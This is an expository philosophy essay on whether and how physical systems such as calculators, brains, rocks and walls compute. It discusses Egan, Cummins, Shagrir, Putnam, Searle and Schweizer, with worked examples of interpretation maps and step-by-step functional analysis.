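Egan's critics have also asked how scientists could find the right groups without using cognitive content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe the usual procedure. Experimenters look for a neural signal that correlates with a cue, a feature of a stimulus or a piece of behaviour. They provisionally take the signal to represent that thing, then refine their ideas of what the signal is and what it represents together. They may end up with a different signal, such as the exact timing of a cell's firing instead of its rate, or the activity of a population instead of one cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too important in finding the vehicles to count as a mere gloss.

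Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that a feature of a stimulus is not itself content. The causal relation between the cell and the feature belongs to the theory, and a provisional label can guide the search without being part of its findings. This seems right about labels. But two research teams might group the states of the same tissue differently, each around the feature it was looking for, and both groupings might fit the causal facts, as two groupings of the water did. Then the scientists' interests would affect fR as well as the gloss.

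Shagrir's objection concerns fI. One electrical gate can count as computing OR or AND, depending on which voltages we read as "true". He describes two set-ups in which the same gate connects touch sensors to a mechanical arm. The OR reading explains how the arm moves in one set-up, and the AND reading explains it in the other. Shagrir holds that the correct reading depends on what the signals represent, such as pressure on the left side of the arm's gripping surface. If so, cognitive content helps determine the mathematical function, so it can't be only a gloss. If Egan says that the theory doesn't determine whether the gate computes OR or AND, then mathematical content becomes a gloss too.

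In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan says that the difference between the set-ups is causal, and that once we specify how the gate behaves under different input voltages, nothing is left for content to determine. But the gate responds to each voltage in the same way in both set-ups, and its responses fit both readings. The gate's connections to the sensors and the arm must therefore be what favours OR in one set-up and AND in the other. Those connections are causal facts, so Egan may still be able to explain the difference without appealing to content. However, they pose a problem for her claim, made about the edge filter, that a mechanism computes the same function whatever it is part of.

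### Whether brains literally compute

Egan has become more cautious about mathematical content. Egan (2018) told a conference audience that we should be "straightforwardly realist" about it. But in her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she sees little point in asking whether structures in the brain really represent vectors. She thinks describing them that way is justified if it captures the causal organisation behind an ability, and she now says that all attribution of content has a pragmatic rationale. Orlandi reports that the book compares this to measurement. We use the number seven to describe an object with a mass of seven grams, but the object has no special relationship with the number. Orlandi wonders whether such a mapping should be called "content" at all.

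Egan still holds that brains literally compute, in the same sense as calculators do. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff denies that we can establish this. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he points to three idealizations in the formula for the edge filter. It treats the incoming light as continuous and free of noise, defines convolution over an infinite area, and assumes infinite precision in its Laplacian. He compares the formula to the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules. Scientists use that law without believing that real gases lack such forces, and he thinks they should treat the filter the same way.

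Egan replies in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that the description is approximately true and that we can still take it literally. Someone who says a table is two metres long is speaking literally, even if the table is a millimetre short. She adds that all physical systems are noisy, so if noise stops brains from computing, it stops laptops too. Kirchhoff answers that his argument is about biology and doesn't depend on what laptops do.

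Much of the idealization disappears if we choose a more modest target function. The row of eight points above needed only a few sums on a short list of numbers, without infinite area or precision. A brain could literally compute that, just as an eight-digit calculator adds the numbers that fit on its display. Noise remains, but a good grouping can absorb some of it, because fR groups slightly different physical states together.

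Kirchhoff's other objection is harder to answer. It concerns Egan's example of a calculator that goes from the states for 53 and 47 to the state for 100. He says we can interpret the calculator as adding, but it doesn't follow that it really adds. Egan asks what more a physical system could need in order to add than a causal organisation that we can interpret as addition. Her reply is convincing only if most systems lack that organisation. If a suitable grouping of states and assignment of numbers could make almost anything add, we would learn very little about the calculator from being able to interpret it this way.

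## Breaking a function into sub-functions and interpreting the states in between

Mapping a calculator's key presses and displays onto numbers can show that it multiplies, but not how. To find out how, we have to break multiplication into simpler functions and look for the machine states that link one to the next.

### Functional analysis

In his 1975 article, Cummins contrasts two ways of explaining what something tends to do. One is to cite a general law. For example, water pushes every submerged object up with a force equal to the weight of the water the object displaces. A cork released under water rises because it weighs less than the water it displaces. This explanation doesn't break the cork's tendency to rise into simpler abilities.

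Functional analysis breaks an ability down into simpler ones. An assembly line can make a product because the worker or machine at each point can do one small job, and the jobs happen in an order that produces it. A circuit diagram analyses a device's abilities in the same way. Each symbol stands for any component that can do a certain thing, and the lines show how the components connect.

Cummins thinks an analysis is more interesting when the simpler abilities are much less sophisticated than the original ability and different in kind from it, so that they need complex organisation to produce it. His example of an analysis that does badly by this standard explains the noise typical of mammals by the sounds that the parts of the circulatory system make. The analysis is true, but it explains a noise by smaller noises. By contrast, a computer can solve logic problems although its parts can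 only store 1s and 0s. Those parts are far from able to solve a logic problem by themselves, so the program that organises them explains a great deal.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* applies the method to colour vision. Three kinds of cone cell in the retina respond differently to different wavelengths of light, other cells combine their responses, and the resulting signal goes to the visual cortex. We can then analyse the cones' own abilities, which depend on how their pigment molecules react to light. According to the article, this analysis is only half of the explanation, because researchers must also show that some physical structure has the simpler abilities. Until they do, they have described one possible way of seeing colours, which may not be the way humans see them.

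### What keeps the steps in order

As Shagrir points out, the account of computing in *Interpretational Semantics* closely resembles functional analysis, although Cummins doesn't use that term there. Each elementary step of the program is a function that the computing system simply satisfies. *Interpretational Semantics* compares executing a program to following a recipe. Most people can't turn eggs and butter into hollandaise sauce directly, but the recipe breaks that function into ones they can satisfy directly, such as adding three eggs to a bowl.

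A machine could have all the abilities a program needs and still use them in the wrong order. Cummins explains the order by treating the program as a flow chart, with a physical function in each box and arrows that represent causal links. If the state produced by one step triggers the next, the steps happen in sequence, so Cummins doesn't require a separate unit to store the program and direct the rest of the machine. A system executes the program if the flow chart, read this way, gives "the (or a)" causal structure of the system. By including "or a", Cummins allows one system to have several such structures.

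### A commuting condition for each step

The steps that the machine satisfies are physical, so they need interpreting, just as the whole physical function did. Suppose the physical function g consists of a step g1 followed by a step g2, and we want to say that the machine computes the target function f by applying f1 and then f2. The interpretation function I already covers the inputs and outputs. We now have to extend it to the middle states, which g1 produces and g2 takes as its inputs. For a machine that multiplies 27 by 32 by first finding two smaller products and then adding them, the diagram has three columns:

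```
target function:     (27, 32)  --f1-->  (54, 810)  --f2-->  864
                        ^                   ^                ^
                        | I                 | I              | I
                        |                   |                |
physical function:      x      --g1-->      m      --g2-->   y
```

Each half of the diagram has its own commuting condition. It is easiest here to write them as equations:

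I(g1(x)) = f1(I(x)), for every input x

I(g2(m)) = f2(I(m)), for every middle state m that g1 can produce

If both steps meet their conditions, the whole machine meets its condition too:

f(I(x)) = f2(f1(I(x)))
= f2(I(g1(x))), because the step g1 commutes with f1
= I(g2(g1(x))), because the step g2 commutes with f2
= I(g(x))

The same reasoning works for any number of steps, since we can join each new step to the ones we have already checked.

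An account of a device can identify the whole function correctly but get the sub-functions wrong. Suppose a device takes a number, adds one, and doubles the result. Given 5, it goes to 6 and then to 12. Someone might claim that it doubles the number and then adds two, which gives the same output for every input. On that account, the middle state should stand for 10. But if the device uses the same numerals inside as on its display, the middle state stands for 6, so the account is wrong about both steps.

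If we are free to read the middle numerals differently, we can still save the claim by letting 6 stand for 10, 7 for 12, and so on. A claim about steps is therefore only as strong as the limits on how we may read the middle states. One limit is that I is a function, so a given state must stand for the same thing whenever it occurs. If a state of the multiplying machine stands for 54 when the machine is working out 27 × 32, it must also stand for 54 when the machine is working out 18 × 43, where 54 is 18 × 3.

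### Two ways to get from 27 × 32 to 864

The multiplying machine in the diagram uses partial products, the method most people learn at school. It multiplies 27 by the 2 in 32 to get 54, multiplies 27 by 30 to get 810, and adds the two to get 864. We can break these steps down further. To get 54, we multiply 2 by 7, which gives 14, write the 4 and carry the 1, then multiply 2 by 2 and add the carried 1. To add 54 and 810, we add the digits in each column, such as the 5 and the 1 in the tens column.

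A different machine could multiply by repeated addition. It starts with a total of 0 and adds 27 to it 32 times. It also has to know when to stop, so each of its middle states must stand for two numbers, the total so far and the number of additions left:

(0, 32) → (27, 31) → (54, 30) → ... → (837, 1) → (864, 0)

This machine has one sub-function, which it applies over and over. If t is the total and c is the count, the sub-function takes (t, c) to (t + 27, c − 1), and the machine stops when the count reaches 0.

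The two machines compute the same function, but we would have to look for different states inside them. Finding states that stand for 54 and 810 wouldn't be enough, because the repeated adder, which adds 27 each time, also reaches 54 after two additions and 810 after thirty. However, the partial-products machine has to keep 54 until it can add it to 810, while the repeated adder replaces it with 81 at the next addition. The repeated adder also passes through 108 and needs a count that goes down by one each time, neither of which the partial-products machine requires.

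### Evidence about the steps

Often nobody can look inside a system and identify its middle states, especially if the system is a brain. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, compares these two kinds of multiplier to show how timing can help. A repeated adder takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. The time that a partial-products machine takes depends on how many digits the multiplier has, and 12 and 24 both have two. Counting the operations for a few problems shows how far apart the predictions are:

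| Problem | Repeated adder: additions of 27 | Partial products: multiplications of single digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 × 32 | 32 | 4 |
| 27 × 64 | 64 | 4 |
| 27 × 99 | 99 | 4 |
| 27 × 100 | 100 | 6 |

When the multiplier increases from 99 to 100, the repeated adder hardly slows down, but the partial-products machine slows down noticeably if it carries out the multiplications by zero.

Cummins calls such a pattern an incidental effect because it is a by-product of how the machine multiplies and not part of the ability to multiply. Psychologists may have little interest in such effects for their own sake, but they can use them to choose between theories that agree about the ability. Cummins mentions a result by Paul Smolensky and colleagues about parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. For any parser written in a certain programming language, one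 can construct a neural network that produces exactly the same parses. The program and the network can't be distinguished by their parses, but they predict very different incidental effects.

Timing can also mislead. Cummins imagines a third machine that calculates how long it would take to multiply by repeated addition and delays its answer to match. He suggests two ways to detect the false delay. We might damage the part that calculates it, so that the machine still multiplies but its timing no longer matches. Or we might try very large numbers, because calculating the right delay could itself take too long.

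A similar issue arose in a dispute about mental images. People asked to imagine turning an object take longer the further they have to turn it. Some psychologists thought this was a by-product of rotating a picture-like representation. Others thought people were using what they know about real objects to estimate how long the turn would take, and timing their answers to match. If people's beliefs about turning objects can change their response times, those times are not just a by-product of the underlying mechanism.

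Errors would provide a different kind of evidence. A repeated adder that miscounts by one will give 837 or 891 for 27 × 32, each off by exactly 27. We should expect more of these errors with larger multipliers, since there is more to count. If a partial-products machine has 16 stored as the product of 2 and 7, it will give 866 for 27 × 32 but get 27 × 33 right, because that problem never requires it to multiply 7 by 2. We would not expect a repeated adder to do worse on one of these problems than the other. Some errors would not distinguish the two machines, because both add. If either machine fails to carry when it gets to 54, it will have 44 instead and end up with 854.

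An injury can show more clearly which method a person uses. Someone who could no longer multiply single digits but could still count and add couldn't use partial products, though they could still get 864 by slowly adding 27s. If they could still multiply 27 by 32 as fast as before, they probably weren't using partial products before the injury. But this test works only if an injury can remove one ability and leave the others intact, and the abilities in an analysis may not be separable in that way.

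### Sub-capacities without separate parts

On an assembly line, each ability belongs to a particular worker or machine. Cummins says many artifacts are built this way because it makes faults easier to find and repair. But he insists that analysing an ability is different from taking a system apart. For example, the ability to bake a cake breaks down into abilities such as measuring and stirring, which all belong to the whole cook.

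A system can compute a sub-function without having a separate component for it. Suppose a Turing machine multiplies by repeated addition. It adds, counts and copies numbers along its tape, but it has only one table of instructions and uses the same reading head for all three tasks, so we can't point to a component that is the adder. Cummins makes a similar point about mental arithmetic. Someone who works out 27 × 32 can multiply 2 by 7 and add 5 and 1, but these are abilities of the person, and as far as anyone knows, no component of the person has them.

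*Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* separates two questions that are easy to confuse: which other abilities of the whole system explain a given ability, and what the system is made of. For example, a psychologist can find out that children multiply by repeated addition long before anyone knows which cells are involved.

The interpretation function may map a state of the whole machine at a certain moment to 54. In the Turing machine, that state could consist of the marks on the entire tape, the head's position and the current instruction. The commuting condition allows this because it concerns which state follows which, not where in the machine the state is. An investigator who searched for a "54 component" could fail to find one even though the machine was using repeated addition.

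This bears on the dispute between Egan and the new mechanists, who want the variables in a model to correspond to parts of a mechanism. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* takes a position close to Egan's, arguing that functional analyses can meet the usual standards for a good scientific model without describing a mechanism. Cummins would partly agree, but he holds that the analysis must eventually reach abilities we can explain by how the system is built, because otherwise we have no reason to think it describes how this system does the job. The person who multiplies 2 by 7 must have a brain that makes this possible, even if no single part of the brain does the multiplying.

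### Whether having steps makes something a computer

Cummins uses steps both to explain how systems compute and to define computing. Shagrir thinks the definition fails because having steps is neither necessary nor sufficient for computing. It isn't sufficient because cooking a pie, manufacturing a car and the evolution of a trait all have steps, but none of them is a computation. The hollandaise recipe is an awkward example for Cummins for the same reason, since a cook who follows it satisfies a series of functions in order but is making a sauce rather than computing.

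Cummins can't repair his definition by replying that the multiplier's middle states stand for numbers, whereas a half-made sauce doesn't stand for anything. He says that a machine computes its physical function, from key presses to displays, and that we need interpretation only to say that it adds or multiplies. Shagrir thinks Cummins has this backwards, and that representation does more than steps to distinguish computers from other things.

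To show that steps aren't necessary either, Shagrir uses a machine that Itamar Pitowsky described in 1990. It is an insulated container with two removable barriers that divide it into three equal sections. To average three numbers, we heat each section to a temperature that matches one of the numbers and then remove both barriers. When the temperature has evened out, a thermometer shows the average. For example, if the sections start at 10, 20 and 60 degrees, the container settles at 30.

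We could also remove the barriers one at a time. Without the first barrier, the sections at 10 and 20 degrees settle at 15. When we remove the second barrier, this double section mixes with the one at 60 degrees. The double section holds twice as much, so it counts for two thirds of the result:

2/3 × 15 + 1/3 × 60 = 10 + 20 = 30

Removing the barriers separately gives the same result as removing them together, but in two steps with a middle state between them. If a computation needs at least two steps, the container computes the average when we remove the barriers separately but not when we remove them together. Shagrir finds this absurd, since we can use the container to average three numbers either way. If one step is enough, boiling water and tornadoes would be computing too, since they also go from one physical state to another according to the laws of heat. So the number of steps doesn't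 distinguish computers from everything else.

One could accept that the container doesn't compute when both barriers are removed at once. This is less damaging to Cummins than it seems, because on his account the container would still average, in that it would satisfy a physical function that we can interpret as averaging. He would only have to say that it doesn't compute the average. The same conclusion is more damaging for neural networks. Shagrir's example is a well-known network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to form the past tense of English verbs. It goes from a layer of units for the present tense to a layer for the past tense in a single step, but researchers often treat it as a model case of computation by a neural network.

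Other networks do run through a series of states. Shagrir discusses one that finds a way to place queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. It updates its units one after another until it settles on a solution, so we could count each update as a step. But the particles in a magnetic material also settle through a series of changes, and the same kind of equation describes both. If the network's updates are enough to make it a computer, then the magnetic material would seem to be one too.

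Martin Roth tried to keep the link between computing and programs without requiring a sequence of states. In 2005 he proposed that a network executes a program if its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, are derived from the way the program's steps depend on one another. Two networks that each multiply in one step would then execute different programs if the weights of one were derived from partial products and the weights of the other from repeated addition. Gualtiero Piccinini replied that such a network computes the function that the program defines without executing the program.

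Piccinini's description fits the commuting condition better. A one-step network has no state between the problem and the answer, so it has nothing that could stand for 54. The weights may not preserve the difference between two programs either. In the simplest case, a connection multiplies its signal by 6. Its designer may have arrived at that weight by doubling then tripling, or by tripling then doubling, but the weight is 6 either way.

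Shagrir accepts that functional analysis may be a suitable way to explain the container when we remove the barriers one at a time, while equations for heat flow explain it better when we remove them together. But he denies that this difference in explanation decides whether the container computes.

For some abilities, we can say what the function is only by describing the steps that compute it. A chess position usually has several intelligent moves, and a good player may choose different ones on different days. According to Cummins, this means that no single function from positions to moves counts as playing intelligent chess, and in practice we can specify a chess function only by writing an algorithm for it.

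Averaging is simpler, because we can specify the function without any steps and then ask which steps a given device takes. We can check a claim that Pitowsky's container first averaged 10 and 20 and then included the 60 by reading the thermometers while it runs. There should be a time when the first two sections are both at 15 degrees and the third is still at 60. If both barriers came out together, there was no such time, though the container still settled at 30.

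## Maps made after the fact

We decide that 15 degrees will stand for 15 before we read the thermometers in Pitowsky's container. If we may instead choose the map after seeing what a system does, we can find almost any calculation in it. Cummins noticed this problem in his own account of the adding machine.

### Turning an adder into a multiplier

Suppose we want to say that an ordinary adding machine multiplies. We read the key presses as usual, so the presses for 2 + 3 stand for the pair (2, 3). But we read the display as the product of the two numbers just entered, so after 2 + 3, the display "5" stands for 6. Read this way, the machine always gives the correct product.

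In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins calls this cheating. The rule builds multiplication into the interpretation function, so we have to multiply 2 by 3 ourselves to find out what the display stands for. If we can do that, we don't need the machine. The rule also doesn't depend on what the display shows, so we could apply it with the display covered. The machine shows "4" after both 2 + 2 and 1 + 3, but under the rule that "4" stands for 4 (2 × 2) in the first case and 3 (1 × 3) in the second.

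An obvious remedy is to require that each display always stand for the same number and that the map preserve the structure of the target function. Addition and multiplication differ in structure. Zero times any number is zero, for example, but no number stays the same whatever we add to it.

Cummins finds this remedy much too weak. Suppose we read the keys as usual but take each display to stand for 2π times its usual value. After 3 + 4, the display "7" then stands for about 43.98, the circumference of a circle whose radius is the sum. The same rule applies to every display and gives 2π(x + y) for every problem. Yet Cummins denies that a simple adding machine computes 2π(x + y), because the machine computes only x + y and the multiplication by 2π occurs in the interpretation.

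Some unusual maps seem more acceptable. If every numeral n on the adding machine's keys and display stands for 2 to the power n, then 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32, and the machine multiplies powers of two without error. People wouldn't normally call it a multiplier, yet engineers multiplied for centuries with slide rules, which work in a similar way by adding lengths along a logarithmic scale. The only difference may be that a slide rule has its map printed on it.

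### Why direct interpretation is hard to define

Cummins wants to allow only direct interpretations, in which the system does the computing and the map is relatively trivial. The multiplying adder suggests that the map in a direct interpretation should not contain the target function and should depend on the states it interprets. Cummins calls these conditions "very shaky" and shows how to get around both.

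We can avoid multiplying by using a table. An adding machine that accepts two single digits has only a hundred possible problems, so the table can list what the display should stand for after each one. Someone has to multiply to write the table, but not to use it, and Cummins can't see how to base a definition on how the table was made. One could object that looking up an answer is a way of computing it, and he thinks this objection has some justification.

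But that objection also applies to maps that nobody wants to exclude. On an adding machine that works in base 3, the display 1120 stands for forty-two, because 27 + 9 + 6 + 0 = 42. Most people would find this translation about as hard as adding. With practice they might read 1120 at a glance, and Cummins supposes that someone could learn to "read" products off the adding machine just as easily. He therefore wants directness to depend on something like the complexity of the map, not on the user's effort.

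Complexity is an objection to the table, which would need 10 quadrillion rows for a calculator that accepts two eight-digit numbers. The original rule, "multiply the two numbers entered", avoids this objection because it is shorter than the rule for reading base 3.

The requirement not to ignore the display is even easier to meet. Cummins keeps the multiplying rule but adds that the display "5" means there is no answer. Anyone using the new rule has to look at the display every time to check that it isn't "5", but this doesn't make the map any better.

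A strange target function can be a problem even if the map is simple. Cummins defines a function that is the same as plus except that Richard Nixon takes the place of 5. Under this function, 2 plus 3 is Richard Nixon, and 4 plus Richard Nixon is 9. We can read every display as usual, except that "5" now stands for Nixon. Cummins replies that the display doesn't track Nixon, because they are connected only by a function somebody "cooked up". But he has no general account of what makes this a bad target, which he says embarrasses him.

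He leaves directness undefined but assumes it exists. His reason is that the standard explanation of adding machines is correct, and it would be empty if every map were acceptable. This is reasonable for adding machines, since nobody doubts that they add. It is less helpful with brains, because there we need to know which maps are acceptable before we can judge whether the explanation is correct.

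### A middle map made to order

A claim about steps requires the map to fit the inner states too. For a large class of machines, this added constraint is trivial, although Cummins says in *Interpretational Semantics* that having to interpret a system's component functions is "not a trivial constraint by any means".

Suppose that a machine's physical function g consists of a step g1 followed by a step g2, and that the machine already instantiates the target function f:

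I(g(x)) = f(I(x)), for every input x

Suppose someone splits f into f1 followed by f2 in any way they like, perhaps without looking inside the machine. To show that the machine computes f by these steps, they need an interpretation of the machine's intermediate states under which each step satisfies its own commuting condition.

So far, I covers only the inputs and outputs. If no middle state is also an input or an output, we are free to decide what the middle states stand for. Suppose too that g1 keeps different inputs apart, so that each middle state m comes from exactly one input x. We can then let m stand for whatever f1 gives for that input:

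I(m) = f1(I(x)), where m = g1(x)

The step g1 commutes with f1 because we defined the map to make it do so. The step g2 commutes with f2 as well:

I(g2(m)) = I(g2(g1(x))), because m is g1(x)
= I(g(x)), because g is g1 followed by g2
= f(I(x)), because the machine instantiates f
= f2(f1(I(x))), because f is f1 followed by f2
= f2(I(m)), by our definition of the map

Suppose a machine multiplies two numbers by copying them into memory and then looking up their product in a ready-made table, but someone claims that it uses partial products. For 27 × 32, the middle state is a stored copy of "27, 32". Under the made-to-order map, this copy stands for the partial products (54, 810), and the table lookup counts as adding them. Both steps commute for this problem and every other.

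We could also claim that the machine has finished multiplying as soon as it has copied the numbers. If we let f1 be multiplication and f2 be the function that leaves a number unchanged, the stored copy of "27, 32" stands for 864.

The machine has only copied its input. To read the copy as (54, 810), we have to recover 27 and 32 from it, then multiply 27 by 2 and by 30. Those multiplications are f1, so the map contains the whole sub-function we wanted to find in the machine, just as the rule for the adding machine contained multiplication.

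The proof doesn't actually require g1 to keep all inputs apart. It requires only that g1 never merge inputs that f1 treats differently:

if g1(x) = g1(y), then f1(I(x)) = f1(I(y))

If this condition holds, every middle state receives exactly one value, and the proof works as before. If it fails, some middle state would need two different values, so no map can work.

Suppose someone says that the first two gates of the XNOR circuit count the 1s in the input and the third gate checks whether the total is even. This claim fails because the first two gates both output 1 on the inputs 0000 and 1111, so the same joint state would have to stand for both 0 and 4.

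But a defender of the counting claim could redefine the middle state to include the input wires, which may still carry the four original digits while the third gate is working. If they do, 0000 and 1111 no longer merge, and the claim passes. The commuting condition concerns only which state follows which, not causes, so it allows this redefinition even though the third gate has no connection to the input wires.

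In classical physics, an isolated system never goes from two different exact states to the same one, so there is no merging at the level of exact physical states. The gates merge inputs only because we group exact states by the voltages on particular wires, using what Egan calls a realization function. A claim about steps can therefore be refuted only if we settle the grouping before looking for a map. The same construction works for longer chains of steps, provided no state has to stand for two things, and researchers have proved a related result for neural networks.

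### Putnam's rock

Putnam's theorem is that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). An open system, such as a rock, is one that outside influences can reach. The proof, in *Representation and Reality* (1988), covers automata without inputs.

Putnam's theorem assumes that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, and that the system is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times. Putnam's reason for the second assumption is that radiation from some natural clock reaches every such system. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel out, but he accepts the assumption because a theorem about all systems that never repeat themselves would still be a strong result.

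The construction has four steps:

1. Choose an automaton and a period of time. Putnam's automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and his period runs from 12:00 to 12:07.
2. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s1 be the set of all the exact states that the system passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. Since the system never repeats itself, no exact state belongs to two of these sets.
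3. Define a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6". Philosophers call such states disjunctive because "or" joins their members.
4. Let a stand for A and b stand for B.

The rock now goes through the same sequence as the automaton. By grouping the seven sets differently, we can make the same rock follow an automaton that cycles through three states, P, Q and R:

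| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact states of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Putnam's automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | P | Q | R | P | Q | R | P |

Putnam also has to show that being in state a causes the rock to enter state b. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows that the rock is in state a at a certain time and knows the conditions at its boundary from that time on. Using the laws of nature, this being could work out the rock's exact state and everything that follows. Chalmers rejects this step because the transition should also hold in conditions that never arose.

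Many people first object that a and b are arbitrary collections rather than real states. However, every computational state is a collection of exact states, including a "high" voltage in a circuit. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural collections that would block the proof. In practice, though, an engineer can decide whether a voltage counts as high without knowing when it occurred, while nobody could decide whether an exact state of the rock belongs to a or b without a record of what the rock did that day.

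This also explains why nobody can use the rock as a computer. Suppose the automaton's successive states stand for the digits of π. We must already know which digit goes with which minute to build the map, so we can't learn a new digit from the rock. With a calculator, we decide how to read the display first and can then learn the answers to sums we have never done.

We cheat with the multiplying adder in the numbers we assign to its displays, and with the rock in how we group its states. In Egan's terms, the adder still has a reasonable realization function, because we group its displays as usual.

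For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam's result is weaker. He claimed that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements the automaton, because we can group its inner states after the fact as before. He did not claim that a rock implements every such automaton. A rock can't accept coins or display numbers, and we can't let just anything count as doing so.

Chalmers uses two automata to show how much this still allows. One always outputs 0. The other does a long calculation to test whether its input number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, a simple device that always outputs 0 also implements the prime tester. Putnam concluded that functionalism, if correct, would imply behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

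Putnam's construction resembles the result about the middle map, since in both cases the inner steps can always be mapped once the inputs and outputs are right. Putnam's construction covers only one occasion and uses the passage of time to distinguish the states, while the middle map covers every input and uses g1 to distinguish them. Chalmers found that a record of past inputs can do this for automata.

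Putnam's proof is a good reason to reject the simple mapping account, on which any map from a system's actual states to an automaton's states is enough for the system to implement the automaton. Shagrir points out that, on this account, a rock would already be solving the problem of placing queens on a chessboard, by a slow algorithm and a fast one at the same time, so the effort to find better algorithms would be wasted. But the proof gives no reason to doubt that calculators add. At most, it means that calculators and rocks have some uninteresting computations in common.

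### Searle's wall

Two years after Putnam's book, Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* argued from the fact that people could build a computer out of almost anything. He cites Ned Block's logic gates made with cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn's suggestion of using trained pigeons. Nobody thinks we could make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. He argues that a computer's physics matters only because it lets us assign 0s and 1s and the transitions between them.

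Searle infers that we could assign 0s and 1s to any object. He argues that a wall counts as running WordStar because some pattern of molecular movement in it has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, he says, it runs every program, including any that the brain runs.

He doesn't prove this, but Jack Copeland did in 1996, though Copeland didn't accept that such a wall really computes. As Shagrir explains, Copeland labels parts of the object as registers, the small stores in which a computer holds values, and lets a register move to a different part of the object over time. If the object has enough parts, some labelling will always fit the program. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (Schweizer 2019) reports Copeland's remark that this is essentially an objection Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman argued that a collection with enough members has any structure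 we like if we can choose the relations between them.

Searle doesn't rely much on the wall example. He expects that a better definition of computation could exclude it, perhaps by requiring causal relations between the program's states. But he thinks a deeper problem would remain, because "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". By syntax he means being a symbol of a certain type, such as a 0, regardless of what the symbol means. An object has its mass whether or not anyone is there, but a voltage is a 0 only if someone treats it as one. Similarly, he says, we might find chair-shaped rocks on an uninhabited island, but they wouldn't function as chairs until somebody used them.

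Searle thinks that breaking a function into smaller ones does not help either. Suppose a computer multiplies 6 by 8 by repeated addition, and performs each addition in binary by writing and erasing single digits. Daniel Dennett and others hoped that this kind of analysis would remove the need for an intelligent reader inside the system, because the simplest operations require no intelligence. Searle replies that someone still has to interpret those operations as operations on 0s and 1s.

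He has no difficulty with commercial computers, because their users supply the interpretation, but a brain has no such user. He thinks asking how the visual system computes an object's distance is like asking how a nail computes how far to go into a board.

Cummins and Searle would disagree about whether an object exactly like a calculator could add if it had formed by chance on an empty planet. On Cummins's account it could, because it would satisfy a physical function that we can interpret as addition. On Searle's account it wouldn't compute anything until somebody assigned an interpretation to it.

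Searle is right that we choose the labels "0" and "1", but he also grants that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain with the same structure as a program running on his computer. If a stricter definition made such patterns rare, finding one would still be a discovery about the brain. Searle would answer that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the neurons, so it can't explain how the brain works. That objection is about what counts as an explanation, so it needs support beyond what he says about walls.

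In The New York Review of Books, he makes the more cautious claim that nobody has yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically digital computers, not that nobody could.

### Schweizer's defence of the unrestricted map

Most replies to these arguments restrict which maps count. Schweizer allows any map and accepts that one system therefore implements an enormous number of computations, but denies that this harms the computational study of the mind.

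Schweizer discusses a bucket of water, an example that goes back to Ian Hinckfuss in the 1970s. Suppose scientists discover which program the human brain runs. The bucket has so much molecular activity that, under some map, it runs the same program. Schweizer keeps the map, and thinks the right response to the objection that the bucket implements the program is "Yes, and so what?" He avoids concluding that the bucket has a mind by rejecting the computational sufficiency thesis, the assumption that running the right program is enough for having a mind.

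He argues that the thesis would be very odd in any other science. Geologists have no simple sufficient condition for a mass of rock to be a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for a mass of cells to be a brain. He thinks having a mind is likewise a matter of degree and depends on many different abilities. A bucket of water has none of these abilities, so a science of the mind has nothing to explain about it.

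Scientists trying to explain a particular ability can choose among the maps. If we describe a Coke machine as an automaton, the inputs must be real coins and the outputs real cans of Coke, so we can't reinterpret a can as a flask of vodka. The inner states must belong to the causal chain that leads from the coin to the can. For a brain, Schweizer requires that neuroscientists have reason to recognise the states, and that the map predict new behaviour and new brain states. He regards these as requirements for a good explanation in a particular science, not as conditions for "real" computation.

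Schweizer's *Computation in Physical Systems: A Normative Mapping Account*, also from 2019, explains why he would not build a causal requirement into the definition. He imagines working by hand through a small Turing machine that adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s, drawing the tape after each step. He makes each new drawing because he understands the instructions and decides to follow them, not because the previous drawing causes it. Yet a person calculating with pencil and paper was Turing's original model of computation, and we can see that the drawings are correct without knowing anything about the causes in the person's brain.

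The drawings in this example affect one another through the person, so the example is weaker than it looks. If someone secretly changed a digit, a careful person would notice and continue differently, so the whole system, including the person, has causal links between steps. Schweizer says that the same sequence of drawings is also a computation when it appears on his screen as part of a document, but changing one drawing there would leave the others as they were. It seems better to call the on-screen sequence a record of a computation, for the same reason that we distinguished a working lamp from one that happens to flicker at the right moments.

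Schweizer requires nearly as much as his opponents do of a map that is meant to explain an ability. They disagree mainly about whether the rejected maps still count as implementations. This matters much more to those who accept the computational sufficiency thesis than to an engineer, because they would have to say that the bucket has a mind if such maps count. *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) treats the theorem as a practical challenge for people who try to compute with unusual physical systems. It proposes looking for the automaton that a system "naturally" implements, with an emphasis on how someone could use the system.

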